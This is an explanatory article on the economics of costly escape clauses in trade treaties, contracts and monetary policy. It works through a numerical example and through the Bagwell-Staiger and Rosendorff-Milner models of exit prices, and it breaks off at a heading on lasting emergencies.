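# Costly Escape Clauses: Formal Models of Flexibility and Credibility in Agreements

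## What is an escape clause, and what problem does it solve?

An escape clause is a term that lets a party suspend an obligation for a time, under stated conditions or at a price, while the agreement stays in force. Negotiators commonly use escape clauses because keeping a promise in every circumstance will sometimes ruin a party, yet the promise is worth little to anyone who relies on it if that party can drop it whenever it likes.

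The best-known escape clauses are in trade treaties. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty later succeeded by the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that has promised low tariffs may temporarily raise one if a surge of imports hurts a domestic industry. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) describe how the government must negotiate compensation with the exporters it has hurt or face equivalent retaliation, and afterwards returns to its low tariff with its reputation intact. Its partners accept this because they may one day want to use the same clause.

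Exit means temporarily suspending an obligation, and the exit price, written p, is what a party gives up when it uses the clause. The price is compensatory if it goes to the injured partner and burned if it benefits nobody (economists call this deadweight cost or money burning). Negotiators who write an escape clause trade credibility, the partner's justified belief that the other side will keep its obligation, against flexibility, the freedom to depart from the obligation when circumstances change. Models of this tradeoff come from monetary policy, contract theory, international relations and the economics of trade agreements.

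### Other ways out of an obligation

A government that breaches a trade agreement may do the same thing as a government using an escape clause, which is to raise a tariff, but its partners did not agree to the breach beforehand and may retaliate or treat the whole agreement as over. Withdrawal is permanent, and the party that leaves gives up the benefits along with the duties. Expiry ends the obligation for everybody on a date fixed in advance. Commodity agreements typically run for five to seven years, after which the members have to negotiate afresh, according to *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001). Renegotiation rewrites the terms. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but its members can modify it, at first only by unanimous consent and, after thirty years, by majority rule. The 2001 paper classes escape clauses as "adaptive" flexibility,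 which isolates an unusual case and leaves the rules alone, and renegotiation and expiry as "transformative" flexibility, which reopens the rules.

Koremenos and her co-authors wanted to explain why some international agreements contain such terms and others do not. They assumed that states design agreements deliberately, to solve particular problems, and put forward sixteen conjectures, three of them about flexibility:

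- Flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world, because states that dislike risk fear being locked into terms that turn against them.
- Flexibility increases with the severity of conflict over who gets what. States bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time, and a flexible agreement lowers the stakes.
- Flexibility decreases with the number of parties, since renegotiating, and policing self-serving readings of an escape clause, costs more in a crowd.

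Eight case studies followed. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) reported in *Rational Design*, the project's concluding article, that all five studies that addressed the conjecture about uncertainty supported it. Three of four supported the conjecture about distribution (the exception dealt with treaties on prisoners of war), and the only study that addressed the conjecture about numbers supported it. These results are encouraging, but the test was not severe, because the editors had asked contributors to concentrate on the conjectures most relevant to their cases. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, also objects that the literature has relied heavily on institutional outcomes as evidence for its models. Two of the project's contributors, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, pointed out that rigidity has benefits, since states prefer binding and specific rules when each side's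 gain depends on the other carrying out the exact terms of an exchange.

In a random sample of 149 international agreements that Koremenos analysed, 24 percent of the human rights agreements contained escape clauses, compared with 5.4 percent of the economic ones. Rosendorff and Milner, however, report that almost all trade agreements include some form of safeguard. The two findings need not conflict, since trade agreements are only one kind of economic agreement, but they are a reason not to generalise from the GATT.

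### Why agreements do not list every emergency

Parties would hardly need a costly escape clause if they could list every emergency in advance and say what should happen in each. Contract theorists call an agreement that provides for everything a complete contract. Hart (2017) observes in his economics Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that actual contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things. He gives the example of a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are many possible impurities, so it is hard to specify in advance what "pure" means. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. The mine can now demand a high price for switching, because the plant would pay heavily to bring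 coal from anywhere else. Economists call this hold-up, and it is one argument for agreeing on the terms of relief at the start, before either side can exploit the other's dependence.

Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, groups the usual explanations for such gaps into three. The parties cannot foresee some contingencies. They could foresee others, but these are so numerous that describing them all would cost too much. And a court must be able to understand the terms and establish the relevant facts, which is costly and sometimes impossible. Tirole doubts the first explanation, at least as the models use it, because they assume rational parties who choose a contract to maximise their expected payoff, and such parties must already know a good deal about what payoffs may arise. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, turned this into a general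 claim that difficulty in describing future events need not prevent an optimal contract, provided that the parties can attach probabilities to their possible payoffs. Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model meant to give the incompleteness of contracts a rigorous basis.

One of Tirole's examples shows how parties can contract over something they cannot describe, and where this fails. A research unit works on an invention for a customer that neither can describe in advance. Under their contract, the researcher presents a technique and the customer either takes it at a fixed price or refuses it and pays nothing. A court only has to check whether the customer took the invention, not judge the invention itself. This works as well as a full description would, so long as the two cannot strike a new deal afterwards. If they can, and the invention is worth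 10 and the contract price is 8, the customer can refuse it, act as though it were useless, and then bargain from scratch. If they split the gain equally, the researcher gets 5 instead of 8.

This depends on the distinction between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court. The customer's trick works because the researcher and the customer both know that the invention is good, but the court does not. An exit price uses the same idea as their contract. It applies to the act of suspending, which everyone can see, so nobody has to define an emergency in words.

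### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Two parties each owe the other a service every period. Suspending the service reduces the partner's payoff by 6 and raises the suspender's by θ, the temptation. Each period, θ has a 90% chance of falling between 0 and 5 and a 10% chance of falling between 20 and 30, with all values within each range equally likely. Both parties know these odds, but only the suspender sees θ. An emergency is a period in which the temptation exceeds the harm to the partner, so here it is any period in which θ falls in the upper range.

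The temptation averages 2.5 in ordinary periods and 25 in emergencies. Counting the suspender's gain and the partner's loss together, and taking a kept obligation as zero, the three benchmarks are:

| Arrangement | When a party suspends | Joint gain per obligation per period |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Always | 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 25 − 6 = −1.25 |
| Rigid compliance | Never | 0 |
| Suspension in emergencies only | When θ exceeds 6 | 0.1 × (25 − 6) = 1.9 |

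Each party owes one service and receives one, so the same figures give what each can expect per period. The rigid promise beats having no agreement by 1.25, but it is still wasteful, because in an emergency a party gives up between 20 and 30 to spare its partner a loss of 6. An escape clause can raise the expected value from 0 under the rigid promise to 1.9. No arrangement can do better, because suspending only in emergencies means suspending exactly when the gain outweighs the harm. The size of the improvement depends on how bad emergencies are. If suspending in an emergency gained a party 10 on average instead of 25, the clause could add only 0.4, while the rigid promise would beat having no agreement by 2.75.

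### What makes the gain hard to collect

The temptation in the example is private information, a fact that only one party observes. This is worse than the position of Tirole's customer and researcher, who both knew the truth but could not prove it. Verifying a claim, which means establishing it to the satisfaction of the partner or a third party, usually costs something. Hart describes a commercial version of the problem in which a buyer privately learns how strong demand is, a seller privately learns about supply, and the quantity they ought to trade depends on what both report.

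A party may lie about whether it faces an emergency, so theorists ask whether a rule is incentive compatible, meaning that each party does best for itself by following the rule, including by reporting truthfully. Suppose the two parties in the example agree that either may suspend in an emergency, with no proof required. A party with a temptation of 4 then gains 4 by declaring an emergency and faces no penalty, and a party with a temptation of 1 likewise gains 1. Both parties always declare emergencies, and the agreement is back at −1.25. Koremenos and colleagues also apply the test to enforcement, arguing that an institution that relies on its members to impose sanctions will last only if those members have a reason to impose them.

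Where no court can compel performance, as between most states, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party keeps it only because losing future cooperation would cost it more. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single period each party gains θ by suspending, whatever the other does, and yet on average both end up worse off when both suspend. If they meet only once, both suspend. If they meet every period, a party that suspends today can expect to lose the partner's service from tomorrow on, and how much this deters it depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of one unit received next period. Suppose that any suspension ends the rigid agreement for good. The suspender then loses 1.25 in each later period, and those losses are worth today

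1.25 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 1.25 × δ / (1 − δ).

With δ at 0.9, this comes to 11.25. Every emergency offers at least 20, so a party would break the rigid agreement in the first one. The threat outweighs a temptation of 30 only if δ is 0.96 or higher. Koremenos and colleagues measure the severity of an enforcement problem by the lowest discount factor that will sustain cooperation. Beyond the 1.9, an escape clause may also preserve an agreement that would otherwise collapse in the first emergency. Rosendorff and Milner set out to show this, among other things, with their model of trade agreements.

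Another difficulty arises even between parties who want the same thing. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called a policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, given what people have already done and assuming policymakers will choose the same way later. They showed that the best plan is often inconsistent, a problem now known as time inconsistency. For example, a government that would prefer nobody to build on a flood plain may announce that it will not build dams there. But people build houses there anyway, because they foresee that dams will be the best policy once the houses exist.

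Their main case was inflation. They took unemployment to follow

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*,

where x is inflation, xᵉ the inflation that people expect, u* the natural rate of unemployment and λ a positive constant. Once people have formed their expectations, a government can reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster than expected. But people who understand the government's position expect it to do so. The term in brackets is then zero on average, unemployment stays at u*, and the country has inflation with nothing to show for it. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences pointed out in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the result does not depend on any conflict of aims between government and citizens, nor on unforeseen shocks. Models of fixed exchange rates that permit devaluation in a crisis build on this argument.

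A party that holds an escape clause is in much the same position as that government. Beforehand, it wants its partner to believe that it will suspend only in emergencies. Once the partner relies on the service, any temptation above zero is a reason to suspend. Kydland and Prescott did not regard uncertainty as the central issue, since a rule can make policy depend on whatever people can observe. That remedy is unavailable in the worked example because the partner never sees θ. The partner sees only whether the other side suspends and what it gives up to do so.

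## Why must suspending an obligation cost anything?

A free escape clause ruins the agreement in the worked example, where a party can only provide the service or suspend it. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, found that a free clause is also worthless in a tariff agreement, even though a government can depart from its promise of low tariffs by a little or by a lot. They worked out three kinds of cost that could give the clause value.

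### What a government wants and what its partner loses

In the model, two countries each import one good from the other. A tariff of τ raises the price at home by 4τ/7 and lowers the price foreign exporters receive by 3τ/7, so foreigners bear part of the burden. The free-trade price is about 0.57, and a tariff of 1/6 stops trade altogether.

Each government adds up its consumers' surplus, tariff revenue and producers' profits, but weights the profits of producers who compete with imports by γ, which represents political pressure and lies between 1 and 7/4. At γ = 1 the government cares only about national income, and at higher values it favours those producers. Each government gets a new γ every period, which the other government cannot see. Foreigners may well notice the lobbying, but the model only requires that they cannot verify how strong it is.

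If it could choose alone, a government would set the tariff

τ = (8γ − 5) / (4(17 − 2γ)),

whereas the tariff that maximises the two governments' combined welfare is

τ = 4(γ − 1) / (25 − 4γ).

| Political pressure γ | Tariff the government would choose alone | Jointly efficient tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.086 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| 1.75 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The first tariff is higher because a government acting alone ignores the exporters' loss. The gap closes as pressure rises, because a high tariff leaves little trade on which exporters can lose. "Efficient" here is judged by the governments' own objectives, which take lobbies into account, and consumers might disagree.

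Ideally, each government would apply the efficient tariff for its actual pressure. For a government with γ = 1, that tariff is zero, but the government would prefer 0.05. It can get that tariff by claiming that its pressure is 1.25.

### Why a ceiling beats an exact tariff

The governments could agree in advance on either an exact tariff, which each must apply whatever happens, or a ceiling, under which each may choose any tariff. The best exact tariff is the efficient one for average pressure. If γ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 1.6, the average is 1.3 and the best exact tariff is 0.061.

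If the same number is a ceiling instead, governments under strong pressure still charge 0.061, because they would like to charge more. A government with γ = 1 cuts its tariff to 0.05, which benefits both it and its partner. Since the ceiling no longer forces any government's tariff up, the negotiators can raise it to accommodate the governments that need more. They should set it at the efficient tariff for the average pressure among the governments it restrains, which here is 0.094. The half of governments with γ above 1.3 charge the full 0.094, and the rest charge less.

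*Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information* (Bagwell 2009) shows that an exact tariff can even be worse than no agreement, using a version of the model in which pressure takes only two values. If these are 1 and 1.7, with a 40% chance of the higher one, the paper's formulas put the best exact tariff at 0.056. This agreement makes things worse at both levels of pressure. Without it, a government under low pressure would charge 0.05, and one under high pressure would charge 0.158, very close to the efficient 0.154.

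Real trade agreements set tariff ceilings, called tariff bindings, and many governments charge less than the ceilings allow. The gap is large. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, cite a simulation in which world trade falls by 9.9 percent if the major economies raise their tariffs to the ceilings.

A ceiling has to be self-enforcing, however. Bagwell and Staiger assume that if one government breaks it, both permanently return to setting their tariffs unilaterally. The government with the highest γ gains most from breaking the ceiling, so the discount factor has to be high enough to deter that government. If the discount factor is a little too low, the governments have to accept a higher ceiling.

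This threat works because a tariff above the ceiling is a visible breach. It does not deter a government from falsely claiming an emergency, because an honest government in trouble would act the same way and the partner cannot tell when to retaliate. Only a cost that falls on every use of the clause, honest or not, can discourage false claims.

### Why a free escape clause adds nothing

Bagwell and Staiger model the escape clause as a second, higher ceiling for exceptional times. Suppose the ordinary ceiling is 0.08 and a government whose pressure γ exceeds 1.4 may go up to 0.12. A government with γ = 1.35 wants to charge 0.101. If it tells the truth, it can charge only 0.08, so it claims an emergency and charges 0.101. Governments with γ below about 1.2 want less than 0.08 and do not care which ceiling applies. The lower ceiling therefore restrains no government, and the agreement amounts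 to a single ceiling of 0.12.

No other pair of ceilings beats the best single one either. If the ordinary ceiling is so high that no government below the threshold wants to exceed it, it has no effect. If the emergency ceiling is the lower of the two, governments under heavy pressure will deny that they have an emergency. This result requires that governments have private information and can choose any level below the ceiling. If either condition failed, a pair of ceilings could do better. Rosendorff and Milner had already noticed that governments will abuse a costless escape clause.

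### Three ways to make exit costly

One remedy is to require any government that uses the clause to apply a fixed high tariff. Suppose the ordinary ceiling stays at 0.094 and the emergency tariff is 0.141, which a government with γ = 1.6 would choose on its own. A government with γ = 1.4 would prefer 0.109, but it stays under the ordinary ceiling because 0.094 is closer to 0.109 than 0.141 is. Only governments with γ above about 1.45 use the clause. Most of these have to set a higher tariff than they want, which hurts them and their partners, and this loss is the cost of using the clause. Bagwell and Staiger argue that the loss may be worth accepting when governments are too impatient to sustain the best ceiling. The clause then gives the most tempted governments a legal way out, and it reduces the agreement's value only slightly if such heavy pressure is rare.

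The exit price can also be a side payment to the partner that rises with the tariff. With such payments, Bagwell and Staiger obtain their strongest result, that sufficiently patient governments can reach the efficient tariff at every level of pressure. Governments will report the pressure they face honestly only if each small increase in the tariff raises the payment by exactly what that increase is worth to them. At the efficient tariff, the importing government gains as much from the last small increase as the exporting one loses. Their formula implies that if a government with γ = 1 pays nothing, every other government pays exactly the loss that its tariff causes. Governments need patience because they can now cheat in two ways, by raising the tariff and by not paying.

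GATT and WTO rules have never required cash payments between governments, but Bagwell and Staiger suggest that compensation and retaliation under GATT's escape clause may have served the same purpose. They also point to voluntary export restraints, under which exporters limit their sales and earn a higher price on what they still sell, so that the importing country in effect pays them for the protection. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards prohibited such restraints and, for actions that meet certain criteria, dropped compensation and retaliation for the first three years. The model gives some reason to regret both changes, unless the WTO's stronger legal procedures can establish the facts directly.

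The same agreement introduced a third kind of cost. A government that protects an industry under the clause for some number of years must then wait equally long before it can do so again. In the simplest version of this rule, a government that uses the clause in one period cannot use it in the next. Let V be the value today of having the clause available from next period on, and V₀ the value of having to wait first. The exit price is then

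p = V − V₀.

A government that suspends an obligation under a waiting period pays nothing, but it gives up the chance to deal with an emergency next period, a loss that matters less to it the greater its present need. Bagwell and Staiger prove that, when political pressure is evenly distributed and governments are patient, adding a slightly higher second tariff ceiling with a waiting period does better than the best single ceiling alone.

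In the worked example, with δ at 0.9, a one-period wait is equivalent to an exit price of only about 2.5, and about half of all ordinary temptations exceed that. The shortest wait that deters every ordinary suspension is four periods, equivalent to a price of about 5.9. But the parties must then provide the service even in emergencies that arrive during a wait. The clause is available in ten periods out of fourteen on average, so the joint gain falls from 1.9 to about 1.36 per period.

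### The case for a cap and no exit

Perhaps the parties should omit an escape clause and just choose the cap well. Economists call this the delegation problem, in which a principal lets a better-informed but biased agent choose from a set of permitted actions, with no payments between them. Often the best set is every action up to a cap.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott had described. Their central bank is tempted to inflate, but it also has private information about the state of the economy, which is a reason to give it some discretion. They found that the best rule is a legal cap on inflation. The cap gets tighter as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the private information, and in the extreme case the bank has no discretion.

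Amador, Werning and Angeletos reached a similar conclusion about saving in 2006. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) describes a version for public budgets. Before the government learns how urgent its spending needs are, it values the future properly. Afterwards it multiplies all future welfare by some β below 1 and wants to overspend. A government without this bias could have full freedom, and if its needs were public, a rule could fix the right spending for each level of need. Because the government is biased and its needs are private, the best rule is a minimum level of saving or, for a government, a limit on debt.

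In these models, a government that spends up to the limit today faces no penalty tomorrow. Halac and Yared explain that if needs are independent from one period to the next, future penalties would fall equally on governments that report truthfully and those that lie, and so would achieve nothing. If needs persist, the best rule loosens future discipline after high spending. This penalizes a government that overstates its needs, because a government whose needs are low today will probably have low needs tomorrow, when loose rules do the most harm.

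Persistence causes trouble for tariff ceilings too. Bagwell shows that if political pressure is permanent, a government that charges less than the ceiling reveals that it is under little pressure, and therefore that it would not retaliate strongly against a partner who cheats. To avoid looking weak, it may charge the full ceiling even though it would prefer a lower tariff. The inflation result also assumes that unemployment depends only on the current surprise in inflation. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information* (Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara, 2014) uses a model in which expected future inflation matters as well, and finds that an inflation target that depends on past events can do as well as the best possible mechanism.

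### When a cap is enough

Amador and Bagwell worked out general conditions for a cap to be the best arrangement, even when the parties could also allow more extreme actions at a burned price, such as wasteful paperwork. Let x be the party's action (in the tariff model, the profit that the tariff secures for home producers) and γ its private need. The party gets γx + b(x), and its partner gets v(x), which falls as x rises. If a party with need γ_c would choose exactly the cap on its own, the best cap x_c satisfies

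−v′(x_c) = E[γ | γ ≥ γ_c] − γ_c.

The left side is the harm to the partner from raising the cap slightly. The right side is the average amount by which the needs of the parties at the cap exceed γ_c. A higher cap would harm the partner more than it would help these parties, and a lower one would restrict them too much.

For this cap to beat an escape clause with a burned price, needs must not become too extreme at the top. Rearranged, the condition is that for every γ above γ_c,

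E[γ′ | γ′ ≥ γ] − E[γ′ | γ′ ≥ γ_c] ≤ κ(γ − γ_c).

κ measures the curvature of the parties' joint welfare relative to that of the suspending party's own payoff. It is at most 1, and it is 2/3 in the tariff model. If needs are evenly spread, raising the threshold by 1 raises the average need above it by 1/2, so the condition holds. The condition fails if most needs are modest and a few are enormous, because a clause used only for those few is worth its cost.

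A second condition applies below the cap. If the agreement forbids a narrow band of permitted actions, some parties in the band move down to its lower edge, which helps the partner, and the rest move up to its upper edge, which hurts the partner. Forbidding the band is worthwhile only if low needs are much more common than high ones. Amador and Bagwell show that, when the best cap restrains some parties but not all, both conditions hold if κ is at least 1/2 and higher needs are never less likely than lower ones. In the tariff model, the likelihood may even fall as needs rise, as long as it falls slowly enough.

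In Bagwell's case with two levels of pressure, a tariff cap can do worse than an agreement that permits only two tariffs. If pressure is either 1 or 1.7, the agreement could permit only tariffs of 0 and 0.154. A government under low pressure would like 0.05, which is closer to 0, so it chooses 0 and the outcome is fully efficient. If the two levels of pressure are closer together, the low-pressure government would falsely claim high pressure. The best agreement then sets the high tariff above its efficient level to make lying less attractive.

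When pressure is evenly spread, Amador and Bagwell's cap is optimal, yet Bagwell and Staiger's waiting period improves on the best cap. The results seem to differ because a waiting period is partly a transfer. The government that used the clause loses an option, but its partner gains from the lower tariff. Amador and Bagwell instead assume a wasteful penalty, which lowers joint welfare by as much as it hurts the party that bears it. They find that governments can improve on a cap if they have a sufficiently efficient way of paying each other. An agreement could also keep the cap and let a party exceed it when it can prove its emergency at some cost.

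The worked example is far from the conditions that favour a cap. Suppose a party could withhold part of its service, with its gain and its partner's harm proportional to the part withheld. A party with any temptation at all would withhold as much as the cap allowed. Because the average temptation of 4.75 is less than the harm of 6, the best cap is zero, which is the rigid promise with its joint gain of 0. As the threshold rises from 0 to 5, the average temptation above it rises from 4.75 to 25, whereas the condition allows a rise of at most 5. A burned exit price of 5 does better because it stops every ordinary suspension and leaves a joint gain of 0.1 × (25 − 6 − 5) = 1.4.

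## How high should the price of exit be?

The price of exit can be too high as well as too low. In the worked example, a burned price of 5 stops every ordinary suspension, and so would a price of 10. But nobody can force a party to pay. In an emergency, a higher price makes it more attractive to suspend service, refuse to pay and let the agreement collapse. Rosendorff and Milner worked out the upper and lower limits in their model of trade agreements.

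### Two governments without an escape clause

Two countries trade a single good, which one firm in each country produces. Each government sets its trade barriers every period. As in Bagwell and Staiger's model, it weights its firm's profits by γ, which reflects political pressure, changes every period and cannot be seen by the other government. Neither government can foresee later shocks to γ. Rosendorff and Milner deliberately leave the cause of these shocks unspecified, so it could be a surge in foreign competition, a new technology or a reform of campaign finance.

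If both governments keep their barriers at the level that is best for the two together, each receives C. If each does what suits it alone, both receive N. A government that raises its barriers while its partner complies receives D, and the partner receives S. Because D > C > N > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The gain from defecting, which here means suspending without paying, is

B(γ) = D − C,

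and it grows with political pressure. In the worked example B is simply θ, C is 0 and N averages −1.25.

Suppose first that the agreement has no escape clause and that any defection ends it for good. A government that defects gives up C − N, on average, in every later period. The agreement survives only if this loss outweighs the largest gain that political pressure can ever produce, B_max, which requires

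δ > B_max / (C − N + B_max).

The worst possible shock determines the required discount factor, however rare that shock is, which is why the worked example's threshold is 0.96. If one period in a million brought a temptation of 300, the agreement's value would barely change, but the parties would need a discount factor of 0.996 to be sure of keeping the agreement.

### Comply, pay or defect

An escape clause gives each government a third option:

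| Choice | Payoff now | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | C | The agreement continues |
| Pay and suspend | D − p | The agreement continues |
| Defect | D | Both receive N in every period |

Let G be the average payoff per period while the agreement lasts, counting suspensions and the prices paid for them. Keeping the agreement alive is then worth

L = (G − N) × δ / (1 − δ)

today. A government complies if B(γ) is below both p and L. Otherwise it pays when p is no more than L and defects when p is more than L.

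Political pressure affects only the choice between complying and suspending. Once a government suspends, it gains D whether it pays the price of exit or defects, so the size of the temptation doesn't affect which of the two is better. A government willing to pay the price in a mild emergency is therefore also willing to pay it in the worst one.

This is why cooperation survives with less patience. The discount factor now has to satisfy

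δ ≥ p / (G − N + p),

so the price takes the place of the worst shock. At a price of 5 in the worked example, G is 1.4, G − N is 2.65 and the threshold is 5 / 7.65, or about 0.65. The agreement is also worth more than the rigid one (2.65 per period instead of 1.25), which lowers the threshold further.

Rosendorff and Milner write K for the highest price a party will pay to stay in. K is the price p at which p equals L, which itself depends on p. In the worked example, with δ at 0.9, K is about 14.9.

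A government pays the price without a court having to collect it, because losing the agreement would leave it worse off. It has to pay visibly, or its partner will treat the suspension as a defection. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that an international institution mainly has to check that governments have paid and tell the others. Their price is burned, meaning that it reduces the suspending government's payoff without increasing its partner's.

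They also claim that, with a clause, governments can cooperate at any discount factor, because negotiators can lower the price until even impatient governments will pay it. This goes too far. Their proof counts the benefits of cooperation from the current period but the punishment only from the next one. If both start in the next period, a clause with a price of zero leaves a government with nothing to lose, because everyone suspends all the time anyway. Lowering the price makes it easier to pay, but it also makes the agreement less worth paying for. In the worked example the prices that a party would rather pay than defect are:

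| Discount factor δ | Payable prices |
|---|---|
| Below 0.65 | None |
| 0.7 | 3.9 to 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 to 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 to 14.9 |

A weaker version of the claim holds. An escape clause saves the agreement for a wide range of discount factors, from 0.65 to 0.96, but it does not help parties with lower discount factors, who care less about the future.

### Too cheap and too dear

The next table fixes δ at 0.9 and varies the price. The middle columns assume that both parties always pay when they suspend.

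| Exit price p | How often a party suspends | Joint gain per obligation per period | Value today of continuing | Would a party pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −1.25 | 0 | Nothing to pay |
| 2 | 64% | −0.73 | 4.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 28% | 0.51 | 15.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 10% | 1.4 | 23.9 | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 19.4 | Yes |
| 15 | 10% | 0.4 | 14.9 | No |
| 25 | 5% | −0.175 | 9.7 | No |

If the price is too low, suspension becomes routine. At a price of 2, a party suspends in nearly two periods out of three, and the result is worse than a rigid promise that both sides keep. The agreement is very stable but achieves little. Rosendorff and Milner see this failure in Bretton Woods, the postwar system of fixed exchange rates. It let a country devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that even economists could not define precisely, and governments did so often. *Does Institutional Design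 Matter?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2016) found that unconstrained escape provisions make agreements less effective at increasing trade, and that adding some restrictions more than makes up for this.

If the price is above K, a party in an emergency will defect rather than pay. At a price of 25, it gains at least 20 by defecting and loses a future worth only 9.7, so the agreement breaks down in the first emergency. At least one of the two parties has an emergency in 19 percent of periods, so the agreement lasts about five periods on average. A clause that nobody will pay to use is equivalent to no clause, and Rosendorff and Milner show that an agreement without one eventually collapses unless the governments are very patient. Their example is the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept European currencies within agreed bands. Its members tolerated fewer realignments as they moved towards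 monetary union, and Britain and Italy left in 1992.

So a more rigid agreement can be less stable. Raising the price makes a party keep its obligation in more periods, but if the price exceeds K, a single shock can destroy the agreement.

In the worked example, setting the price too low is worse than setting it too high. At the outset, an agreement with a price of 5 is worth 26.5 more to each party than no agreement. With a price of 25 it is worth 11.6 more, because the parties still benefit until the first emergency. With a price of 2 it is worth only 5.2 more. The same pattern holds for small errors. Compared with a price of 5, a price of 4 reduces the payoff by 0.89 per period, whereas a price of 6 reduces it by 0.1. Negotiators who are unsure how large ordinary temptations can get should therefore set the price a little high, so long as they stay well below K. This advice depends on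 the gap between ordinary temptations and emergencies. If temptations were spread smoothly from 0 to 30, a higher price would also prevent some worthwhile suspensions.

Rosendorff (2005), in *Stability and Rigidity*, applied the same reasoning to the WTO's dispute settlement procedure. He argues that the procedure gives governments more opportunities to suspend their obligations temporarily when political pressure is unexpectedly high, although lawyers often think it makes trade rules stricter. Governments cooperate less in any one period, but the system is less likely to break down, and a wider variety of countries will accept it. In his model, the WTO both judges disputes and provides information.

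A penalty set at the right level can still be too low if it comes late. WTO disputes have often taken years, and the complaining government may not retaliate until they end. When δ is 0.9, a price of 5 that falls due three periods late is worth only about 3.6 today, so it no longer deters temptations between 3.6 and 5.

Agreements also differ in depth, meaning how much cooperation they require. Johns (2014), in *Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements*, finds that depth makes both full compliance and an agreement's survival less likely, while rigidity makes full compliance more likely but survival less likely. Negotiators who want a deep agreement to last must therefore make it flexible, but they can make a shallow one more rigid. Baccini, Dür and Elsig, in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, find that deep preferential trade agreements do tend to be more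 flexible, though the link is weaker for democracies.

In the worked example, if the parties double the service, and the harm and every temptation double with it, the best price rises from 5 to 10 and both thresholds for δ stay the same. Deepening this agreement makes it less stable only if the temptation grows proportionally more than the benefit. Either way, the price has to rise as the obligation deepens, or it will be too low.

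### Agreeing on the price

Rosendorff and Milner add a stage before trade begins, in which the two governments bargain over the price of exit. Because the governments are identical, both want the price that makes the agreement most valuable. If that price exceeds K, they settle for K.

In the worked example, raising the price slightly has two effects. It deters the party that was only just willing to suspend. That party loses nothing, since it was indifferent, and its partner is spared a harm of 6. But everyone who still suspends burns a little more. If f(p) is the probability density of temptations at p, and F(p) the probability that a temptation is below p, the price should rise as long as

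6 × f(p) > 1 − F(p).

For prices between 0 and 5, the left side is 6 × 0.18 = 1.08 and the right side is at most 1, so each increase is worth making. Between 5 and 20 there are no temptations to deter, and each extra unit of price wastes 0.1 per period, so the best price is 5.

The formula in Rosendorff and Milner's appendix is less favourable to exit. It uses payoffs averaged over all levels of political pressure, even though governments in the model suspend only when pressure is high. In the worked example, this would value a suspension at the average temptation of 4.75, which is less than the harm of 6, so the best price would be high enough that no party ever suspended. The clause could then help only by preventing a collapse. When the payoffs are correctly averaged over only the cases in which governments suspend, the clause also helps by letting parties suspend when suspension is worth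 more than the service.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) had pointed out that patient states find an agreement easier to enforce but have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for a long time. Agreement may therefore come late or not at all. Rosendorff and Milner reply that an escape clause lowers the stakes, since a party that gets a poor deal can later obtain relief at a price. Moreover, neither side knows which of them future shocks will hit.

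The argument is plausible, and they cite the legal scholar Alan Sykes, who held that politicians concede more when they know they can escape a concession later. But their model does not test it. They prove only that the parties can sustain an agreement at more discount factors with a clause than without one. The two governments in the model are identical and have no conflict over the price, so the model leaves out the hard bargaining that worried Fearon.

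Rosendorff and Milner recognise that unequal parties would disagree about the price. A government that can absorb shocks would want a high one, and a government that special interests easily capture would want a low one. Suppose one party in the worked example never has emergencies, while the other has them as before. The steady party will never pay a price of 5 or more. It would like a price above 20, which would make its partner provide the service even in emergencies. But with δ at 0.9, the partner will pay at most 17.8 and will break the agreement if the price is higher. The steady party therefore gains nothing by insisting on more than 5, although it might still do so to win a concession on something else.

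### One price for every emergency

A party with a temptation of 20 pays the same price as one with a temptation of 30. This does no harm in the worked example, because the partner loses 6 in both cases. A uniform price is also hard to avoid. If the parties set a low price for grave emergencies and a high one for lesser ones, every party would claim a grave emergency, since only that party sees its own θ. The price can vary only with things both sides observe, such as how long a suspension lasts. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, the payment can rise with the tariff because the tariff is visible.

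For the same reason, the effective price of exit is the price of the cheapest exit available. Trade law offers several exits. A government can impose antidumping duties on goods that foreigners sell at "less than fair value" without owing the compensation that GATT's escape clause required. Rosendorff and Milner note that some economists regard these duties as a poor man's escape clause. If the parties in the worked example kept their exit priced at 5 but tolerated another priced at 2, they would all use the cheaper one, and the joint gain would fall from 1.4 to −0.73.

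### Emergencies that last

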